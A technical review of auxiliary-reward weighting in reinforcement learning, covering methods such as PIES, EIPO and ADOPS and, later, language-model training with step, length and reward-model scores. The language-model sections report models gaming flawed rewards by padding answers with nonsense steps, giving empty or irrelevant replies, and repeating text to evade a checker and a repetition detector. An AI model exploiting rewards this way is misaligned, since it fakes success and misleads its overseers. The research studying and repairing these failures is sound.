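The simplest timetable lowers the weight by the same amount after every episode. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), introduced in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), does this and also keeps the auxiliary reward out of the task's value estimates. The agent learns two sets of action-values, Q from the task reward and Φ from the auxiliary reward, and chooses the action with the highest

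Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C per episode, reaching zero after C episodes. From then on, the agent chooses actions using only the task's action-values, so it can still converge to the best policy for the task, however bad the auxiliary reward was.

PIES lowers the weight on a fixed schedule without measuring whether the auxiliary reward helps, so the designer has to judge that in advance. In the original tests, the weight fell to zero over 50 episodes when the auxiliary reward gave good advice and over 5 when it gave bad advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises this approach because a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

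A linear schedule is also a poor match for a bonus that is far too large. Suppose the bonus is 10 million per step and its weight falls by 1/15,000 at a time. The last weight above zero still gives the agent 667 per step and the next gives it nothing, so it never trains with a bonus of a useful size. Halving the weight 30 times would bring the bonus down to about 0.01. Even a bonus of 0.14 stays above 0.011, where avoiding the goal pays in a small room, for 92% of a linear decay. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

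If a single critic has learned from the total reward, its estimates also stay inflated after the bonus disappears. With Schraner's gamma of 0.999 and lambda of 0.95, and episodes that never end, each complete fit to the lambda-return then lowers a uniform estimate by only about 2%. An estimate of 10 million would take about 810 fits to fall to 1 (calculated for this reference). PIES avoids this problem because its task values never include the bonus.

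Decay can also break potential-based shaping. If the weight w changes within an episode, multiplying the whole shaping reward by it leaves potentials that no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives the correct form:

γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

Compared with this, the simple product gives the agent an extra γ(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(s′) per step, which is a small fraction of the raw potential. If the weight falls from 1 to 0 over a million steps, the extra reward is about 0.000001 per step when the potential is 1 and about 10 when it is 10 million (calculated for this reference).

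### A constraint on task performance

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the balance automatically. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), trains a task policy on the task reward alone and a mixed policy on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

The constraint is that the mixed policy should earn as much task reward as the best task policy. The two policies take turns collecting data, and they swap when the current objective stops improving. After each round of training the mixed policy, the algorithm estimates how much task return each policy earns and updates α:

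α ← α − 0.005 × (task return of mixed policy − task return of task policy)

α rises when the mixed policy earns less, which gives the task reward more weight, and falls when the mixed policy earns more, because the bonus then seems to be helping.

Chen and colleagues first tested this in a small world with the task reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in new places every episode and so stayed novel. Over five seeds, the dots distracted agents with a fixed bonus, which did worse than agents without a bonus, while EIPO did better than both. Its α started at 0.5, fell for about half a million steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and then rose.

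On 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game, an EIPO run had a 65% chance of beating a run trained on the task reward alone. A run with a fixed weight on the same bonus, random network distillation, had a 49% chance. EIPO had a 59% chance of beating a run whose bonus decayed linearly. In most games α rose over time, which reduced the bonus's relative weight much as a decay schedule does, but in Carnival α fell late in training and the score jumped. In the games where the bonus was most useful, EIPO's average score was 436, compared with 427 for a fixed weight and 384 for linear decay, but the 95% intervals were hundreds of points wide, too wide to tell which method is best in these games.

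EIPO can't correct for a bonus millions of times too large. The Atari runs mostly lasted 3,000 iterations, which allows at most 1,500 updates of α. Even if every update raised α by 0.05, the most the listed clipping range could allow, the task reward's weight would end at about 76 (calculated for this reference). The method worked with bonuses and task rewards that were already similar in size. The gains were less consistent with another curiosity bonus, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting value and step size of α may depend on the bonus.

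### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), from Forbes and colleagues, leaves a bonus alone unless it would make a worse action look better or a better action look worse. It needs separate value estimates for the task and the bonus. For a bonus f, it first computes

d = V_task(s) − Q_task(s, a) + V_aux(s) − γV_aux(s′) − f

This is the extra reward that would make the action's total value equal to the state's total value. The method then adds a correction to the bonus:

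- If the task critic rates the action below the policy's average, the correction is min(0, d − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. This can only lower the bonus.
- Otherwise the correction is max(0, d), which can only raise it.

Take an agent beside the goal that stays put 99% of the time and steps into the goal 1% of the time. The goal is worth 1, the bonus is 0.14 per step, gamma is 0.999, and there is no time limit. With accurate critics, staying has a total value of 13.78 and finishing has 1.14, while the state's total value is 13.65. ADOPS takes 0.13 away from the reward for staying and adds 12.51 to the reward for finishing, which repays the agent for the bonuses it gives up. (This example was calculated for this reference.)

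Both actions now have a value of about 13.65, with finishing worth only ε more. Forbes and colleagues set ε to 0.0000001, which is smaller than the gap of about 0.000001 between neighboring single-precision numbers of this size. In this case, the agent has almost no incentive to reach the goal, even though the correction removes the incentive to avoid it.

Forbes and colleagues proved that ADOPS preserves the best policies if the value estimates are accurate and training settles on a policy that no change to a single action would improve. Because value estimates are much less accurate early in training, the researchers also tested a variant, ADOPES, that multiplies the correction by a weight rising from 0 to 1. The agent starts with the uncorrected bonus, as in PIES, but keeps a corrected bonus until training ends.

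### The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared these methods using PPO and random network distillation, with 20 runs each for the plain bonus, PIES and every version of ADOPS. They adapted PIES by applying its weight directly to the bonus and lowering the weight by 1/15,000 per iteration, reaching zero halfway through training.

PIES did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Its final score was below that of the plain bonus, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). ADOPES had the best final score and beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038). All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES (p < 0.0001 for each).

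The advantage over PIES is much better supported than the advantage over the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues compared three versions with the plain bonus, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017. The results also come from only one game.

The early success of PIES probably had little to do with its schedule. The plain bonus had a weight of 1 throughout, and PIES may have done better because its weight passed through better values as it decreased to zero. A version of ADOPES that started with half the bonus learned faster than the other versions, which supports this explanation. The later fall in performance is harder to explain, because the agents had already learned to collect task rewards. The experiment shows that they needed the bonus to keep doing so, but it doesn't show why.

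### Task first, other aims later

Some auxiliary rewards express preferences about how the agent should do its task, such as using little force, and these can be added later in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with two stages. The first uses only the task reward and any shaping that helps with it. The second adds the remaining rewards at full weight. The agent keeps its network and stored experience, and the algorithm recalculates the stored rewards using the second stage's reward function.

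The switch depends on the actor's loss, which is the negative of the critic's average estimate for the actor's actions. In the simulated control tasks, the loss had to stay below −50 for 20,000 steps, so the critic's estimate had to stay above 50. Both algorithms tested used this threshold, but soft actor-critic had a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99 and TD3 had one of 0.999. Since the task reward was at most 1 per step, 50 was half the highest possible value for soft actor-critic but only 5% of it for TD3 (calculated for this reference).

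Freitag and colleagues added a penalty for large actions to 15 control tasks and trained four seeds per setting for 2 million steps. In one task, a robotic finger has to spin an object. With a penalty weight of 0.5, soft actor-critic scored −118 when it trained on the full reward from the start and 545 when it trained with a two-stage curriculum that introduced the full reward later. The agents without the curriculum had learned to save effort instead of spinning the object.

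The paper describes the curriculum as equal or better in almost all cases, but in its table for soft actor-critic at this weight, the average was higher with the curriculum in six tasks, equal in one and lower in eight. All eight losses and four of the six gains were within the spread between seeds.

In a simulated navigation task, a robot had to reach a goal while also driving smoothly, near a reference speed and close to a planned path. When the extra rewards were added only in a second stage of training, soft actor-critic kept a high success rate at every auxiliary weight from 0 to 1, while agents trained on the full reward from the start got stuck early. Phasing in the extra rewards over 50,000 or 100,000 steps made little difference compared with adding them all at once. In the control tasks, resetting the network at the start of the second stage hurt performance far more than deleting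 the stored experience, so the main benefit there came from the policy learned in the first stage.

A two-stage curriculum does not change which policy is best under the full reward, so if the second stage rewards avoiding the task more than doing it, further training can undo what the agent has learned. In an earlier version of the paper, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) reported that successful policies from the first stage sometimes got worse in the second.

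### A teacher that sets the weights

*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reinforcement-learning agent, the teacher, to choose the weights for the first, the student. The teacher observes the recent weights and the student's task reward and individual auxiliary rewards, then sets each auxiliary weight between 0 and 1. The teacher's own reward is the student's task reward.

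In one simulated task, an off-road vehicle received a reward of 1,000 for reaching its target, much smaller rewards for progress and speed, and penalties for stalling and tilting. The student reached the target in 77% of trials, compared with 34% for fixed weights chosen by experts and 12% for random weights. In a second task, driving through narrow spaces, the student succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 80% for the expert weights.

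On a real one-tenth-scale vehicle, the student succeeded in all five trials, and the policy trained with expert weights succeeded in two. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six (calculated for this reference with Fisher's exact test).

The teacher never phased out the auxiliary rewards. In the off-road task, the weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, while the weights on speed and stalling rose from about 0.52 to 0.65. These are modest adjustments to rewards that experts had already scaled sensibly. A bonus of ten million would need a weight of about one billionth, and these experiments give no evidence that the teacher could find it.

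### A separate policy for each reward

*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) describes MATE, a method that keeps the task and auxiliary rewards separate instead of adding them together. Each agent in a team has one policy for the task reward and another for each auxiliary reward. A controller, trained only on the task reward, selects which policy acts at each step. All the policies learn from the shared experience, with a correction for actions that another policy chose.

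Yang and colleagues place no limit on the size of the auxiliary rewards. A bonus of ten million would inflate the estimates for the policy trained on it, but would never enter the targets of the task policy or the controller. The networks would also have to be separate, for the reasons given earlier.

MATE was tested in a StarCraft battle between small teams of marines, with a task reward of 1 for winning and an auxiliary reward for damage dealt. Agents that learned from the damage reward, alone or added to the task reward, won about half their battles because they had no reason to protect themselves. The task reward alone was too sparse to learn from. MATE won nearly every battle, as did an earlier method that also gives each agent two policies. Switching from the damage reward to the task reward midway through training could destabilise learning, especially in the algorithm based on action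 values.

### If the agent never reaches the task reward

The damage reward made the controller's job easier, because even an agent rewarded only for damage won half its battles. This gave the controller plenty of successes to learn from. If an auxiliary reward keeps the agent away from the goal, there are no successes, so none of these methods has anything to learn from.

| Method | What changes the balance | What happens without a success |
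|---|---|---|
| PIES | Time | The weight falls anyway, leaving only a reward the agent has never seen |
| EIPO | Difference in task return between two policies | The true difference is zero, so only estimation errors move α |
| ADOPS | Whether the task critic rates an action below average | The critic's errors decide which bonuses to correct |
| ADOPES | The same, with a weight that rises over time | The bonus is almost uncorrected at first, then corrected by those errors |
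| Two-stage curriculum | The critic's estimate of the first-stage reward | The second stage should never begin |
| Reward Training Wheels | The student's task reward | Every choice of weights earns the teacher the same |
| MATE | A controller trained on the task reward | The controller has no reason to prefer any policy |

If the weight decays on a fixed timetable, the designer can estimate the risk that the decay will end before the agent first reaches the goal. In the 99-cell corridor from the first section, the coin-tossing agent succeeds in 1% of episodes, so it has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 50 episodes and a 5% chance in five. For a 95% chance, the decay has to last about 300 episodes. These figures were calculated for this report. An agent that learns to avoid the goal will need longer, and one success is rarely enough to learn from.

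Finding the task reward is not enough either, as the fall of PIES in Montezuma's Revenge shows. Freitag and colleagues report that runs which never reached the second stage had failed to learn the task. Runs that did reach it could also fail. In "reacher hard", where a simulated arm has to touch a small target, all four TD3 runs with a penalty weight of 0.5 switched to the second stage, after about 300,000 steps on average. Their final score was −823, hardly better than the −857 without a curriculum. Either the critic's estimate triggered the switch before the policy was good enough, or the policy got worse afterwards.

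### Measuring with an inflated critic

ADOPS, EIPO and the two-stage curriculum all rely on critics, which an over-large auxiliary reward can corrupt. For ADOPS the danger is greatest at the end of an episode. Suppose the auxiliary values are around ten million and the critic overestimates them all by 0.1%, or 10,000. On an ordinary step such a uniform error nearly cancels, as described earlier. On a step into the goal, the next value is exactly zero, so nothing cancels and the correction is 10,000 too high. If the critic underestimates by the same amount, reaching the goal is still 10,000 short of what the agent would need to stop avoiding it. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

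ADOPES would probably start too late to help in Schraner's combined runs. Scores in those runs collapsed within the first ten of 1,000 teacher steps, when a correction that grows linearly would have reached only 1 or 2% of its full strength.

In the two-stage curriculum, the later rewards can't inflate the critic's estimates during the first stage because the critic hasn't been trained on them yet. But if the designer treats a reused value function as helpful shaping and includes it from the start, an estimate of ten million passes any reasonable threshold. EIPO estimates the two task returns with a critic trained only on the task reward, but it trains the task policy partly with the combined critic, and all of these networks share their first layers.

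A task critic learns only from the states that the agent visits, so even one with its own network can't correct a policy that never goes near the goal. The teacher in *Reward Training Wheels* uses a more reliable measure, the task reward that the student has actually collected. A designer could add a similar measure to the other methods by running separate test episodes and changing the weight only in response to the task score in those episodes.

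Choosing an added reward by measured return does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The review of dynamic reward shaping found no method that chooses its added reward this way and also provably leaves the best policies unchanged, though it reports no theoretical obstacle to doing both. It suggests having the algorithm learn only a potential. Measured returns could then guide the choice of potential, and a poor choice would slow the agent down without changing which policy is best.

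## Auxiliary rewards in the training of language models

An added reward can also outweigh the task reward when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning. The model is the agent, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. On mathematics problems, the task reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Designers add rewards for sound reasoning steps, for brevity or for a required format. These rewards don't have to be large to cause problems, because the task reward is itself small.

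### Step rewards that favour padding

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution. Suppose it gives every step 0.2 and the training algorithm adds up the scores. A wrong answer with 20 steps then earns 4, which is more than the 1.6 earned by a correct answer with three steps (0.6 for the steps and 1 for being correct). The table, calculated for this reference, shows what the two answers earn under other rules.

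| Rule for the step scores | Wrong answer, 20 steps | Correct answer, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Add them up, with a cap of 0.5 on the total | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pay each step its score minus the next step's score | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pay only the lowest score | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The cap limits how much reward a model can get by adding unnecessary steps. When the reward for each step is its score minus the next step's score, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, much as they do in potential-based shaping, and the total is the first step's score regardless of how many steps follow.

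Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the padding problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned its score, which was at most 1. Training on the task reward alone raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the summed step scores, accuracy was 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data and fell further in later passes.

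The model learned to write many short, useless steps, some only a word or an emoji. One such answer had a return of 146. The process reward model gave nonsense steps such as "Step nothing" a score of about 0.13, so 39 of them added up to more reward than a correct answer (calculated for this reference).

Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. One was the differencing rule above. The other clips each score at a threshold η:

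step reward = min(score − η, 0)

A good step then receives no reward and a bad step receives a negative one, so padding cannot raise the return. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%. Across six models, adding the repaired step scores to the task reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points. The repairs therefore removed the harm, but the step scores then contributed little. Standardising the scores only postponed the failure, as accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

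Differencing is also less neutral than potential-based shaping because its remaining term depends on the first step, which the model chooses, rather than only on the starting state. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, a first step that scores 0.8 higher adds as much expected reward as a 16-percentage-point increase in the chance of being correct (calculated for this reference).

### Paying for the worst step

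Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. The return from a step is the lowest score from there to the end of the answer, or zero if the worst step has already passed. To get this from ordinary training code, which adds rewards up, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight

exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

At a low temperature T, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. Twenty steps that each score 0.2 receive 0.01 each, or 0.2 in total.

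In the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed step scores, training failed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum step score, the average reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from checking final answers. The best result, 53.3%, came from combining the minimum with checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

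Most of that last gain comes from a single benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. Without AMC23, all three methods average between 45% and 46% (calculated for this reference). On two other base models, the combination led by 2 to 4 points.

The algorithm in these runs had no critic and instead compared each answer with the other answers to the same problem. The summed scores therefore ruined training without inflating a value function. The model wrote more and more of the planning steps that scored well and stopped working out the solution.

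Using the minimum step score as the reward also has a weakness, because leaving out steps can never lower it. When step scores were the only reward, the model was replying by training step 270 with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model gave these replies high scores because its score for a step does not depend on whether anything follows.

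### Brevity rewards in group-based training

Many designers now want shorter answers, but *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with the correctness reward often lowers performance. Part of the reason is that GRPO and similar methods compare each answer's reward with its group's average and usually divide the difference by the group's standard deviation.

If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same task reward, and their total rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) work through the case of two wrong answers in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. With a penalty of β per token and a difference in length of d, the shorter answer's reward is βd/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is also βd/2. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of 1, whatever β is. A tiny penalty therefore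 favours the shorter answer as strongly as a large one would, just as the tiny prediction reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* had as strong an effect as a large one. All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 contain no correct answer (calculated for this reference).

Lee and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with the reward

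c − 0.3 × ℓ / L

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and L is the limit of 8,192. Accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems, fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder competition, accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

The final model did badly even by the reward it was trained on. Applying the reward formula to the MATH-500 results gives 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200 (calculated for this reference, counting all tokens as reasoning). Training shortened the answers well past the point where doing so increased the reward, as one would expect if normalisation had magnified the penalty.

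Lee and colleagues attribute the failures in particular to penalties applied to wrong answers. All eight of their designs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers failed, compared with one of the other six. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the printed formula for some of these runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of their explanation. One of two runs also failed when they gave a fixed brevity bonus for correct answers only.

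The paper's own method also gives the bonus only for correct answers, but it lowers the bonus's weight when accuracy drops by 2 points or more. It kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

### Correct answers with a negative advantage

A brevity reward can discourage correct answers even if it never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, gave a reward of 1 to correct answers up to the median length of the group's correct answers, 0.5 to longer correct answers, and 0 to wrong ones. If a fraction p of the group is correct, and half of those answers are short, the average reward is 0.75p. A long correct answer then has an advantage proportional to

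0.5 − 0.75p

which is negative when p is above 2/3. With 12 correct answers out of 16, for example, the average is 0.5625. The six longer correct answers fall 0.0625 below it, so training makes them less likely. The easier a problem becomes, the more strongly the algorithm discourages long solutions to it.

Vollmer saw a decline of this kind in a single training run of a language model with 10 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose to 43.9% by step 40 and fell to 34.3% by step 78, while the median answer shrank from 1,122 tokens to 676. On average, about 57% of the answers in a group were correct by then, so the reversal can have affected only the easier problems. Vollmer's fix sets any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Vollmer trained other versions of the model with this fix but did not repeat the failed run, so the explanation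 lacks a direct test.

Harsher rules against long answers do more damage. *ExpThink* (2026) tested a rule that gave long correct answers zero reward, the same as wrong ones. The model learned to give very short, mostly wrong answers. It scored 7.9% on the 2024 AIME problems and 43.6% on MATH-500, far below its scores before training.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bonus of 5 for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, which left accuracy at 3%. Another rule in the paper deducted 1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it there. The model learned to keep the correct answer out of its reasoning and guess, and its accuracy was 5.5%.

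It also matters whether the total penalty has a limit. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a constant penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Spreading a fixed total penalty evenly over the steps did better and matched the average accuracy of the paper's own method, but produced longer answers.

### Normalising each reward separately

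*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, gives a familiar reason for normalising each reward within the group before adding them, namely that the most variable one could otherwise dominate:

A = Σₖ wₖ × (rₖ − mean of rₖ) / standard deviation of rₖ

The method comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which then normalises the result again across the whole batch. The table, calculated for this reference, leaves out the batch step and shows a group of four answers with a style score weighted at 0.5.

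| Answer | Style score | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −1.34 | 0.37 |
| Correct | 4 | −0.45 | 0.68 |
| Wrong | 8 | 0.45 | −0.68 |
| Wrong | 10 | 1.34 | −0.37 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them makes both correct answers less likely, because style scores differ by up to 8 points and correctness scores by only 1. Normalising each reward separately puts them on the same scale, so a weight of 0.5 has the intended effect.

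Liu and colleagues tested this with a length reward of 1 for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not it was correct. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Model | Before training | Rewards added first | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

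Separate normalisation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but all three models were still worse at these problems than before training. Under both methods, the models first maximised the length reward, the easier of the two rewards, while correctness fell. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers ran over the limit.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, the 7B model then reached 57.7% accuracy, above its starting point, although 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit, up from 0.2%. When the rewards were added together before normalisation, the same change brought accuracy to only 53.3%.

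Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO is not a substitute for normalising each reward separately. In a task where a model had to call software tools in a set format, GRPO without the division never learned the format in five runs, while ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time and separate normalisation 81%.

*BalCapRL* (2026) gives another argument for normalising each reward separately. It proves that when rewards are added before normalisation, answers with the same total get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. This is a defect only if the total does not reflect what the designer wants. Separate normalisation also changes the objective, because a reward's influence then depends on how much it varies within each group.

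Normalising the correctness and length rewards separately does not help when every answer in a group is wrong. The correctness term is then zero, while the length term still has its full normalised size. Liu and colleagues' conditional reward avoids this problem by giving wrong answers no reward for being short.

### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

No simple rule can check the answer to an open-ended request, so training from human feedback uses a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score replaces the task reward, and a language model can raise that score with answers people would not like.

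Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit what such answers can earn. They subtract the score of a reference answer, written by the model as it was before this training, and apply the sigmoid function:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

An answer that scores the same as the reference earns a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher earns 0.993, so extreme scores bring almost no extra reward.

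Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. After correction for answer length, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons, and the model trained on scores passed through a sigmoid won 70.8%. Rescaling scores to the range between the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%, probably because those limits rise along with the scores.

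Bounded rewards helped partly by making the critic's training error much more stable. With the actor-critic algorithm A2C, the win rate for Gemma2-2B ended at 40% with raw scores and about 74% with the sigmoid. GRPO, which has no critic, stayed stable with both raw and sigmoid rewards. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% against 81%.

Training can also go wrong with GRPO, which has no critic. When Llama3.1-8B was trained this way on raw scores, the scores kept rising while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With a sigmoid applied to the scores, the win rate still fell, but only to about 62%.

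None of these experiments has the growth loop from Schraner's mazes, because the critic's estimates never become the next reward, even where PPO trains a critic. An auxiliary reward can still create an incentive to prolong or shorten an episode, and a reward with a large spread can still hide a smaller one.

### Collapse, or the wrong lesson learned well

Papers on language models often call any sharp fall in accuracy a collapse, but the reward curve can distinguish between two different failures. In a true collapse, the reward falls along with the accuracy. The padded answers reported by Gao and colleagues earned very high returns, so the algorithm was successfully optimizing a flawed reward.

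In one run, Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-9B on a reward model's raw scores. Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, the scores rose while the answers got worse. After about step 2,600, the scores collapsed as well, and the win rate fell to zero.

Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards in a run that also checked final answers, and training later collapsed over just five updates. At update 361, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and by update 365 both rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving such answers a reward of zero helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.
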